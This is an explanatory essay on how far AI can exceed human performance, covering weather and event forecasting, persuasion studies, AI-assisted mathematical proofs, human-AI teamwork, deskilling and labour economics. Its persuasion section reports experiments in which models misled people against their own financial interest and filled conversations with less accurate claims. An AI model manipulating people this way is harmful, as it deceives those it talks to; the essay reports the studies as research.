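Lorenz argued in 1969 that better instruments could not extend weather forecasts indefinitely, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. A mistake about a thunderstorm can double within hours and then spread to the weather system around it. As measurements improve, the remaining errors are in smaller features, where they grow faster, so each improvement extends the forecast by less than the last. If the first halving of the error added two days, the second one day, the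 third half a day, and so on, no number of halvings would add more than four days in total. Estimates of this kind led to the traditional limit of about two weeks for forecasts of day-to-day weather.

AI has improved forecasts within that limit. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned from about four decades of past weather, was more accurate than the leading European physics-based system on 90% of 1,380 measures when its developers tested it in 2023. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim then used GraphCast to test the limit in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025). For forecasts from throughout 2020, they used the weather that followed to calculate changes to the starting conditions that would make each forecast more accurate. These changes reduced the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts remained better than a guess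 for more than 30 days.

No forecaster could do this in practice, because the method uses the weather it is supposed to predict. Vonich and Hakim wanted to know whether an accurate forecast was possible from good enough starting conditions. Their adjustments may have corrected real errors in the measurements, or only cancelled out GraphCast's mistakes. To find out, they gave the same adjusted conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather. The largest drop in its error was 21%, at four days, so much of the original gain was probably specific to GraphCast.

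Using such models to study chaos can also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that tiny errors in Pangu-Weather grow much more slowly than they should according to physics. The two-week limit is less certain than it was, but no real forecast has beaten it. Wherever the limit is, it applies equally to a meteorologist and to a superintelligence with the same measurements.

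### Forecasting world events

Human affairs may have a similar limit. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because much of the remaining error is unavoidable.

Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

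*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

Only the second part measures the forecaster's mistake. When *p* is 0.7, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21 and one who says 0.8 expects 0.22, a difference of only 0.01. But *p* depends on what the forecaster can work out. If a better analyst could divide those 70% events into equal groups with probabilities of 90% and 50%, the minimum expected score would average 0.17. Nobody can tell from the scores of today's best forecasters whether such an analyst is possible, so calling error "unavoidable" makes an assumption about future methods as well as a claim about the world.

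ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accuracy. Some of its questions come from data series, such as share prices, and others from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that GPT-4.5 had the best score of any model in an earlier round, 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

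By July, AI had matched or nearly matched superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes several systems whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The best, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. On market questions, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before.

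Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. Its article *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from a single exercise in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how those people would do on later questions. This is a serious weakness, which the institute acknowledges, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* also objected that superforecasters were well ahead on market questions, by 80.3 to 75.8 in April. Cassi's result three months later has largely answered that objection.

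Market questions are a strange test because ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's current price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether anyone did better than copying it. By August 11, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and none had reliably beaten the price. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest. This is some support for Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted a minimum error that neither people nor machines can get below. But market prices could also be hard to beat because the best forecasters, human and artificial, have already traded on what they know.

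The forecasting site Metaculus has people and AI answer the same new questions, which avoids relying on old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

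The gap between the bots and people has shrunk almost to nothing, and what happens next matters more than how quickly it closed. The bots should stay level with people if people are near the limit, and otherwise pull ahead, as chess programs did some years after Deep Blue. Two seasons with a gap close to zero are consistent with either outcome. Alexander expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

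Even if AI forecasters cannot become more accurate than the best human forecasters, they can be much cheaper. Alexander asked an AI forecaster how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It read 212 sources and answered 7% after five minutes, for $8. A second AI forecaster gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. Limiting AI to human-level accuracy would therefore do little to protect forecasters' jobs.

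People may keep an advantage on less common types of question. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts he spoke to thought AI was improving at these but was still behind top superforecasters. Human and AI forecasters are both bad at forecasting AI itself. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are famous mathematical problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, that each carry a million-dollar prize.

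### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports the largest relevant experiment. Nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom took part, and the researchers tested how well 19 language models could change people's minds on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared the ratings of people an AI had tried to persuade with those of a control group.

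The most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and instructing it in a persuasive strategy did so by up to 27%. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but the same methods made the models' claims less accurate. Larger models were more persuasive, but ten times the computing power added only about 1.6 points.

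These effects are large for political persuasion, but the experiment didn't compare AI with human persuaders, and participants had no money at stake when they agreed with a statement. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, comes closer to the prediction. Participants earned money for correct quiz answers while a chat partner, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, tried to influence their answers. Participants without a chat partner answered about 70% of the questions correctly. This fell to 62% when a person tried to mislead them and to 55% when Claude did. Claude was roughly twice as effective as a person at getting participants to act against their own financial interest.

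The people whom the 2024 model beat in conversation were ordinary participants with a bonus to earn, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction concerns trained people. In an earlier experiment with 4,955 Americans, Hackenburg and colleagues found that political messages written by GPT-4, a 2023 model, were about as persuasive as those by human experts. The prediction has not failed, but it looks weaker here than in forecasting, because AI's lead over amateurs was large and the models were old. A better test would set current models against experienced salespeople, with enough money at stake to give the people being persuaded a reason to resist.

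### Mathematics

In mathematics, it turned out that AI could become much better than people. As late as June 2026, though, the best AI system solved six of the ten problems in First Proof, a test of research problems that the models had not seen. Top mathematicians would have done better, according to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026).

Four months later, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 open problems, and that the manuscripts form 372 groups, each of which solves one problem or makes substantial progress on it. The model made headway on about 9% of the problems. No mathematician had solved any of them, although some had probably received little attention.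 Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026), so people contributed little beyond choosing the problems.

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread, had received more attention than almost any other problem. A standard formula estimates that there are about 37,607,950,000 primes below a trillion, which is only about 38,000 more than the true number. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error at a trillion must be less than about 1.1 million, and the error stays similarly small relative to the size of the numbers as they grow.

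On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages when written out for people. Alpöge instead published it as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

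A computer-checked proof can be valid and still prove the wrong statement, for instance if its author has redefined a term. The communities therefore wrote the statement separately, using only Lean's standard mathematical library, and two tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an independent audit of the proof's code, found that the code does not redefine the hypothesis and relies only on the three axioms that the library normally uses.

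This was a joint achievement. Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, whereas OpenAI used single prompts. Alpöge also chose the approach, adapting a method that had worked on a related problem. But he had not mastered all the mathematics that the proof uses. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who sees in it most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people, if any, know all of that well enough to combine it, which suggests that part of the room for AI to surpass people in mathematics came from the limits of one person's memory and time.

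Finding a proof is also only part of mathematics. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reports that by November 25 a rewritten version had cut the code to 112,827 lines, about 1/150 of its earlier length. A 265-page guide for human readers had also appeared, but it left 13 of the steps it relied on unproved. Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but mostly do not yet know why. Neither result measures how well AI can explain a proof or choose which theorems are worth proving, and these abilities are harder to score.

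### Can a system trained on human text surpass people?

These proofs bear on an old argument that AI cannot exceed human level because it learns by imitating people. A language model learns to predict what a person would write next, so a perfect one would write exactly as people do, mistakes included. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had a related doubt about AI forecasters because language models did not seem good at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he says that language models' solutions to open mathematical problems changed his mind.

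Even a program that only imitates people can outplay everyone it learned from. Suppose 101 players each find the best move 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The most popular move will be the best one at least 98% of the time, so a program can do better than any of them by always playing the move it gives the highest probability. This removes mistakes that players make separately, but not those they share. *Transcendence* (2024), by Edwin Zhang and colleagues, tested the idea with a model trained only on games by chess players rated 1,000 or less. The model played at about 1,500, and by the Elo formula it would score about 95% against the best of those players. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, perhaps because their mistakes were more alike.

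Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. Someone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model would have to factor it, which is far harder than multiplying. Text that records experimental results is similar, since the writer only had to look at the result and the model has to work it out.

Today's systems also learn by trial and error, and in mathematics a program like Lean can check an answer that no person has written. The October and November proofs show that AI that starts from human text can reach results that people hadn't, although the added trial and error means they don't show what imitation could achieve by itself. Genewein and colleagues point out that current models still get their basic concepts from people, so a narrower version of the argument still holds.

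The tasks differ in what limits them and in how close the evidence is to an answer.

| Task | What sets the ceiling | AI against experts now | What would settle how much headroom there is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Perfect play, probably a draw | About 770 rating points ahead | A complete solution of the game, which is far out of reach |
| Go | Perfect play | Far ahead on average, with weaknesses that people have exploited | Whether new programs keep beating old ones, and resist opponents trained to find flaws |
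| Daily weather | Chaos and the accuracy of measurements | Ahead of physics-based forecasts on most measures | Real forecasts that stay accurate beyond two weeks |
| World events | Unpredictability, at an unknown level | About level | Two more years of contests against people answering the same questions |
| Persuasion | How far people can resist, also unknown | Ahead of paid amateurs, about level with experts in writing | Current models against trained persuaders, with real money at stake |
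| Proving theorems | Logic and the cost of searching for proofs | Ahead on many open problems, sometimes with expert guidance | Success rates on problems chosen in advance, with people and AI given equal time |

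## Whether people with AI do better than AI alone

An AI that outperforms people at a task may still do better with a person's help. To find out, researchers have to compare the pair with the AI alone, not just with the person alone.

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, expresses the two comparisons as formulas, where *P* is performance, *H* is the human and *A* is the AI.

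Augmentation = *P*(*H* + *A*) − *P*(*H*)

Synergy = *P*(*H* + *A*) − the higher of *P*(*H*) and *P*(*A*)

If a radiologist finds 80 of every 100 cancers alone, software finds 88 alone, and the radiologist using the software finds 85, augmentation is +5 because the radiologist finds five more cancers with the software than without it. Synergy, also called complementarity, is −3 because the radiologist and software together find three fewer than the software alone.

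### Chess played by people with engines

Chess has the longest record of people working with software that plays better than they do. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults an engine (a chess program) during the game. He drew one such match 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. Six games are a small sample, but equal access to an engine seems to have removed most of Kasparov's advantage.

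From 2005 to 2008, eight online "freestyle" chess tournaments allowed any combination of people and engines. Two American amateurs with ordinary computers won the first, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that teams of people and engines, known as centaurs, outperformed both the best people and the best engines. Players said they could tell where they were better than their program, even though it was stronger overall.

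The moves give a less clear picture. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a stronger 2013 engine to analyse 850 freestyle performances and 849 by engines alone from the same years. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose the later engine's preferred move, but their average error was slightly larger than that of the engines playing alone.

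By 2014 the centaurs' lead was small. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel (2014) reported on a tournament he was directing. After 18 of 29 rounds, centaurs had won 24 games against engines playing alone, lost 13 and drawn 59. They had scored 56% of the points, which corresponds to a lead of about 40 Elo points. If the two sides had been equally strong, chance would have produced a gap at least that large about one time in ten. The centaurs also played White more often, and 20 of their 24 wins came with White. They broke even against one engine that ran on unusually powerful hardware. In a similar tournament in 2017, an engine finished first and the best centaur third.

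Correspondence players can use engines and think about a move for days. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards describes how he beat the Russian champion in 2017 with a move that people and engines had overlooked because it at first seems to lose a piece. Engines based on neural networks then made such discoveries very rare. Edwards won the 32nd world championship with two wins and 14 draws. One win came from an opponent's clerical error and the other from a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). Only one of the other 120 games ended in an ordinary win.

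All these players had engines, so their draws do not directly show how a centaur compares with an engine alone. But Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win one game and still drew it. Engines now play so close to perfectly that neither a person's help nor a better engine could improve the play much.

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* cites a study of chess tournaments which found that once strong engines were involved, ordinary chess ability predicted results less well, and skill at choosing and configuring engines became important. Supporters of augmentation often expect a similar change at work, with people moving from doing a task to directing the AI that does it. In chess, directing engines gave people an advantage over an engine alone for only about a decade.

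Shoresh found that human ideas could still be useful in principle. He combined an engine with Maia, a program that imitates human players. The pair had a lot of potential to beat either program alone, provided something could choose which program's move to play. A neural network learned to make that choice better than a chess expert. But Maia and the network are both programs, so while the experiment shows that a different style of play can help, it doesn't show that a person has to supply it.

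### What the experiments found on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They put the results on a common scale, Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary.

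The combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination did better than about 74% of people working without AI. But the combinations scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of person or AI (*g*) |
|---|---|
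| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |
| Person better than AI when each works alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person when each works alone | −0.54 |

How much people and AI gain from working together depends heavily on which is better at the task alone, as in two tasks with the same experimental design. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If so, as AI improves, more and more tasks will shift from ones where the two together beat either alone to ones where they do worse than the AI alone.

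Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, such as classifiers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the work for generative AI, covering 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. AI agents found and read the studies, and the researchers checked small samples. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35.

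The second figure rests on only 171 results, because the other 91% came from experiments that didn't measure the AI alone. It may also be slightly too low, since picking the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate the better performer's ability. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this is only a correlation. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so it provides little evidence about the newest models.

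### Trials in medicine, coding and research

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), by Ethan Goh and colleagues, compared doctors using GPT-4 against both doctors without it and GPT-4 alone. The researchers randomly assigned 92 doctors to decide how to manage five written cases, either with GPT-4 and their usual resources or with the usual resources alone. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it. GPT-4 alone scored about one point higher than the doctors who used it, a difference well within the margin of error, so the trial found no evidence that doctors with GPT-4 did better than GPT-4 alone.

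Patients may benefit much less from AI than they could. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. When language models were given the same descriptions directly, they identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who consulted those models identified one in less than 35% of cases, no better than a control group that used search engines or other usual methods. Users often left out important details, and sometimes they didn't include the right condition in their answer even though the model had named it.

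In coding, AI at first slowed some experts down. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI allowed on a random half of the tasks. The tasks that allowed AI took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. In a follow-up with newer tools, returning developers appeared to be 18% faster with AI, but the result was uncertain, partly because some developers avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without it. Neither trial compared developers using AI with AI working alone, which is the more important comparison for employers as coding agents improve.

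*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports a trial in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on product development alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI produced solutions that were 0.24 standard deviations better, individuals with AI 0.37 better, and pairs with AI 0.39 better. Adding a human colleague therefore improved solutions by 0.24 standard deviations without AI but only 0.02 with it. This trial did not test AI alone either.

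Controlled evidence is scarcer in pure research. The AI proofs of October and November 2026 involved very different amounts of human guidance, but they solved different problems, so comparing them doesn't show how much guidance helps.

### Why people make good advice worse

A person who reviews an AI's answers can help by correcting its mistakes and do harm by changing answers that were right. Let *p* be the share of answers the AI gets right, *c* the share of its mistakes that the person corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that the person wrongly changes. Together they are right in this share of cases:

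*p* + (1 − *p*)*c* − *pw*

Suppose the AI is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the person corrects half of its ten mistakes, a gain of five. If the person also changes one in ten of the right answers, nine are lost and the total falls to 86. The person with AI does better than the AI alone only if the person wrongly changes fewer than 5.6% of the right answers. This limit gets lower as the AI gets more accurate.

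| AI's accuracy alone | Mistakes per 100 cases | Right answers the reviewer can wrongly change before doing net harm, if they correct half the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 27 | 18.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 5.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 0.5% |

Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement, although both were based on the same image.

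In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Expertise helped, but even experts followed bad advice in many cases they would probably have got right alone.

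In the 2014 freestyle tournament, one player had a winning attack but chose an equal endgame because several engines rated both options as drawn. His opponent, running a different engine, saw the winning move while waiting. On the same test computer, one popular engine took three minutes to find the move and another took at least 80 minutes. Nickel attributes the missed win to trusting the engines too much, though even a more sceptical player would have needed a reason to doubt this evaluation.

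One remedy is to give people and AI separate cases or separate parts of a case, so that the person doesn't have to second-guess every answer. The Swedish mammography trial partly took this approach by using the AI's risk score to decide how many radiologists read each scan. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts to people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive, but three experiments were too few to rule out chance.

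### The mistakes people can still catch

People remain useful as reviewers if AI makes mistakes they can easily see. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes with 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four similar versions, and the researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

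The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. Its score fell to 92.4% when it had to answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each. The top five models averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers came from visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points.

Individual testers working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, even after the researchers had removed every question that fewer than three out of four testers could answer. The leading models were therefore more accurate on a single try than an individual person, although the questions had been selected because some AI model had failed them. The researchers did not measure whether people would be consistent over repeated tries.

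People and models tend to make different mistakes, and this matters more for how well they work together than which of them scores higher. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right. People found it easy to count objects and read text in images, but these were among the tasks where models were least accurate. So a person can contribute even if the AI is better on average, as long as the person knows which answers to check.

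A second AI cannot always replace a human reviewer, because different models can fail on the same question. In one group of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Rerunning the same model doesn't solve the problem either. On average, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. But the need for human reviewers may not last, since Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% on the stricter measure and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%.

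### Testing people and AI together

Most AI tests have the model work alone. In *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game* (2025), Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson propose "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks jointly. According to *UpBench* (2025), which describes a benchmark based on real jobs, such tests could measure how well a system augments people and how easily people can interpret what it does. Developers work hard to raise their scores, so a test that AI can pass only by helping someone might lead them to build more helpful systems.

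Tests of people working with AI are slow and expensive because they need new participants. The results also depend on how skilled those people are and how well they know the tool. By the time researchers finish, developers may have replaced the model. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) acknowledges these difficulties but says they can be overcome and matter less than developing AI that works with people.

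Another weakness, which more funding would not fix, is that participants can simply copy the AI's answers. Researchers would therefore also have to test the AI alone on the same tasks. If people with AI scored higher than both people alone and the AI alone, that would be direct evidence for the kind of AI that Brynjolfsson wants developers to build.

### Whether AI help erodes skill

A person who reviews AI's work needs the skill to spot mistakes, and using AI may weaken that skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it afterwards. The researchers did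 not assign AI at random, so differences between the patients might explain part of the fall.

Randomised experiments on learning have found similar results. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students practising mathematics, some of them with GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chat version did 48% better than the control group on the practice problems, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. Students whose version gave hints written by teachers instead of answers did 127% better in practice and about as well as the control group in the exam.

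Professionals can have the same problem when they learn something new. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic had 52 software developers complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Developers with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The AI group finished only slightly faster, and the difference could have been due to chance. Developers who used the assistant to understand the code tended to learn more than those who had it write everything.

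AI can also teach people things that no person knew. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* describes an experiment in which Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted chess ideas from AlphaZero that did not appear in human games and showed examples to four grandmasters. All four then did better on similar positions. Using AI therefore does not have to cause the loss of skill seen in the other studies.

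Losing a skill does little harm if nobody will need it again, as with looking up logarithms in printed tables. But reviewers who lose skill correct fewer of the AI's mistakes and wrongly change more of its right answers. If their employer then found that AI did better alone, that would be true partly because the employer's earlier use of AI had weakened the reviewers.

### What lasts if AI becomes better at everything

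People could still have useful work even if AI were better at every task, because computing power used for one task cannot be used for another. Economists call this comparative advantage. Suppose an hour of computing can produce 100 market reports or 50 translations, while a person can produce one report or five translations an hour. AI is far better at both, but it gives up two reports for each translation, while the person gives up only a fifth of a report.

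If customers want 50 translations, and ten hours of computing and ten hours of human work are available, the person should translate.

| Who translates | Translations | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI, for one hour | 50 | 900 from AI and 10 from the person |
| The person, for ten hours | 50 | 1,000 from AI |

The person's work allows 90 more reports, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a good wage. Ten hours of the person's time save one hour of computing, so if computing costs $300 an hour, nobody will pay the person more than $30 an hour. If computing costs $30 an hour, nobody will pay the person more than $3.

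The example also assumes that assigning people work and checking it takes no time or resources. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a common analogy in which AGI is to people as people are to ants, and trade with a much weaker partner might still be worthwhile. But people can't explain a job to ants, so they don't hire them.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models a whole economy in which AI can do any work with enough computing power, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which must grow for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which need not.

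People could not keep any bottleneck work to themselves in this economy. Their number is limited, so that work would stay roughly fixed while everything else expanded, and it would hold back growth until AI did it too. Once AI does some of every kind of work, total output is

*A* × (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the supply of computing power, *H* is the computing power needed to replace all the workers, and *A* is the output from each unit of computing. Workers then earn what it would cost to replace them with computing, so total wages are *A* × *H*. If *A* is $1 and *H* is 100 units, more computing makes the economy richer without raising wages.

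| Computing power (*Q*) | Total output | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 | $100 | 50% |
| 900 | $1,000 | $100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $10,000 | $100 | 1% |

Some supplementary work might still be done entirely by people, but it would pay even less than the cost of replacing the worker, because employers would automate any work that paid more.

How soon labour's share would collapse depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. Even at the lower figure, the brains of 4 billion workers would have about 40,000 times the capacity of the world's computers. Genewein and colleagues use growth rates for hardware and investment that together multiply computing capacity almost fourfold a year. At that rate, computers would take about eight years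 to match that total. Many jobs probably need much less computing than a whole brain, so wages in those jobs could come under pressure sooner.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than before AGI, because otherwise some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) reply that his starting point is an economy with no automation, so the result doesn't show that workers would gain from where they are today. They add that the zone would need land and minerals, and AI-run businesses might outbid it for them. Restrepo accepts that scarcity would weaken his argument, but expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

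Thompson and his co-authors add that people value some work because a person does it. Fans watch athletes partly for the human struggle, which more computing would not supply. Thompson and his co-authors also expect full automation to be slow. They cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper than AI for many computer-vision tasks for decades, even if AI's costs halved every year. Genewein and colleagues expect costs to fall faster, which would shorten that period considerably.

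In Restrepo's model, people would still be paid for their work, but the economy would barely change if they stopped working. He writes that today's economy would collapse if half of them stopped.

### When adding people changes nothing

Genewein and colleagues consider similarly defining superintelligence as a system that performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of people. In the formulas for people working with AI, *P*(*H* + *A*) would equal *P*(*A*) across almost all cognitive tasks. Top-level chess is already close to this point.

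They prefer to define superintelligence as outperforming large groups of experts, partly because the alternative could be much harder to meet. If people keep finding ways to add to what AI does, a system could far exceed any group of experts working without it and still do slightly better with human help. They also think the alternative is misleading because, even if people could add no cognitive work, they would still be needed to use the system for things they find worthwhile.

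Researchers could test the alternative definition task by task, by comparing AI alone with AI plus experts. But it would be a poor guide to employment. If a thousand specialists could still improve an AI's results, the system would not meet the definition, even if employers no longer needed anyone else. A system could also meet the definition while athletes and therapists kept their jobs because their customers wanted a person.

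## Whether the direction of AI can be steered

How far AI replaces people depends on both what it can do and how people choose to use it. Since early 2025, Anthropic has tracked these choices in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports based on samples of how people use its model Claude.

### How people use AI now

Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude into five types, two of which it classes as automation and three as augmentation. The automation types are directive conversations, in which the user hands over a task such as translating a document, and feedback loops, in which the user replies only to request changes, such as a more casual tone for an email. In the augmentation types, the user works through a task with Claude over several rounds, has it check their work, or asks it to explain something.

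In its January edition, Anthropic (2026) reported how the shares had moved in Claude's chat service. A few conversations fit neither class.

| Sample | Augmented | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |

Anthropic suggested that new features, such as lasting memory, might explain the return to augmentation in November, though it thought the underlying trend was still towards automation. By February 2026 augmentation had risen slightly to 53%, according to PPC Land, a trade publication.

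Businesses also connect their own software directly to Claude instead of using chat. In September 2025, Anthropic found that 77% of this programmatic use was automated, compared with about half of chat. Anthropic (2026) reported in its March edition that the automated share of programmatic use had since fallen sharply. This may not mean that people are doing more of the work themselves, because Claude Code, an agent that writes software, makes up a growing part of this traffic and splits each job into many small requests, which Anthropic labels separately.

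The stable figures for chat probably understate the move towards automation, because people have been moving coding work from chat to channels where they delegate more. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) found that a typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

None of these shares measures lost jobs. Someone who delegates five tasks and spends the afternoon on a sixth counts as automating five times, even if they are doing their job better. Also, 42% of chats in February were personal rather than for work. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 regular Claude users, and those who automated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects, although people who already like AI may delegate more to it. Over half of those surveyed hoped for meaningful work alongside AI, and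 just over half hoped it would take over the tedious parts of their jobs, so many apparently want both.

### What has happened to jobs

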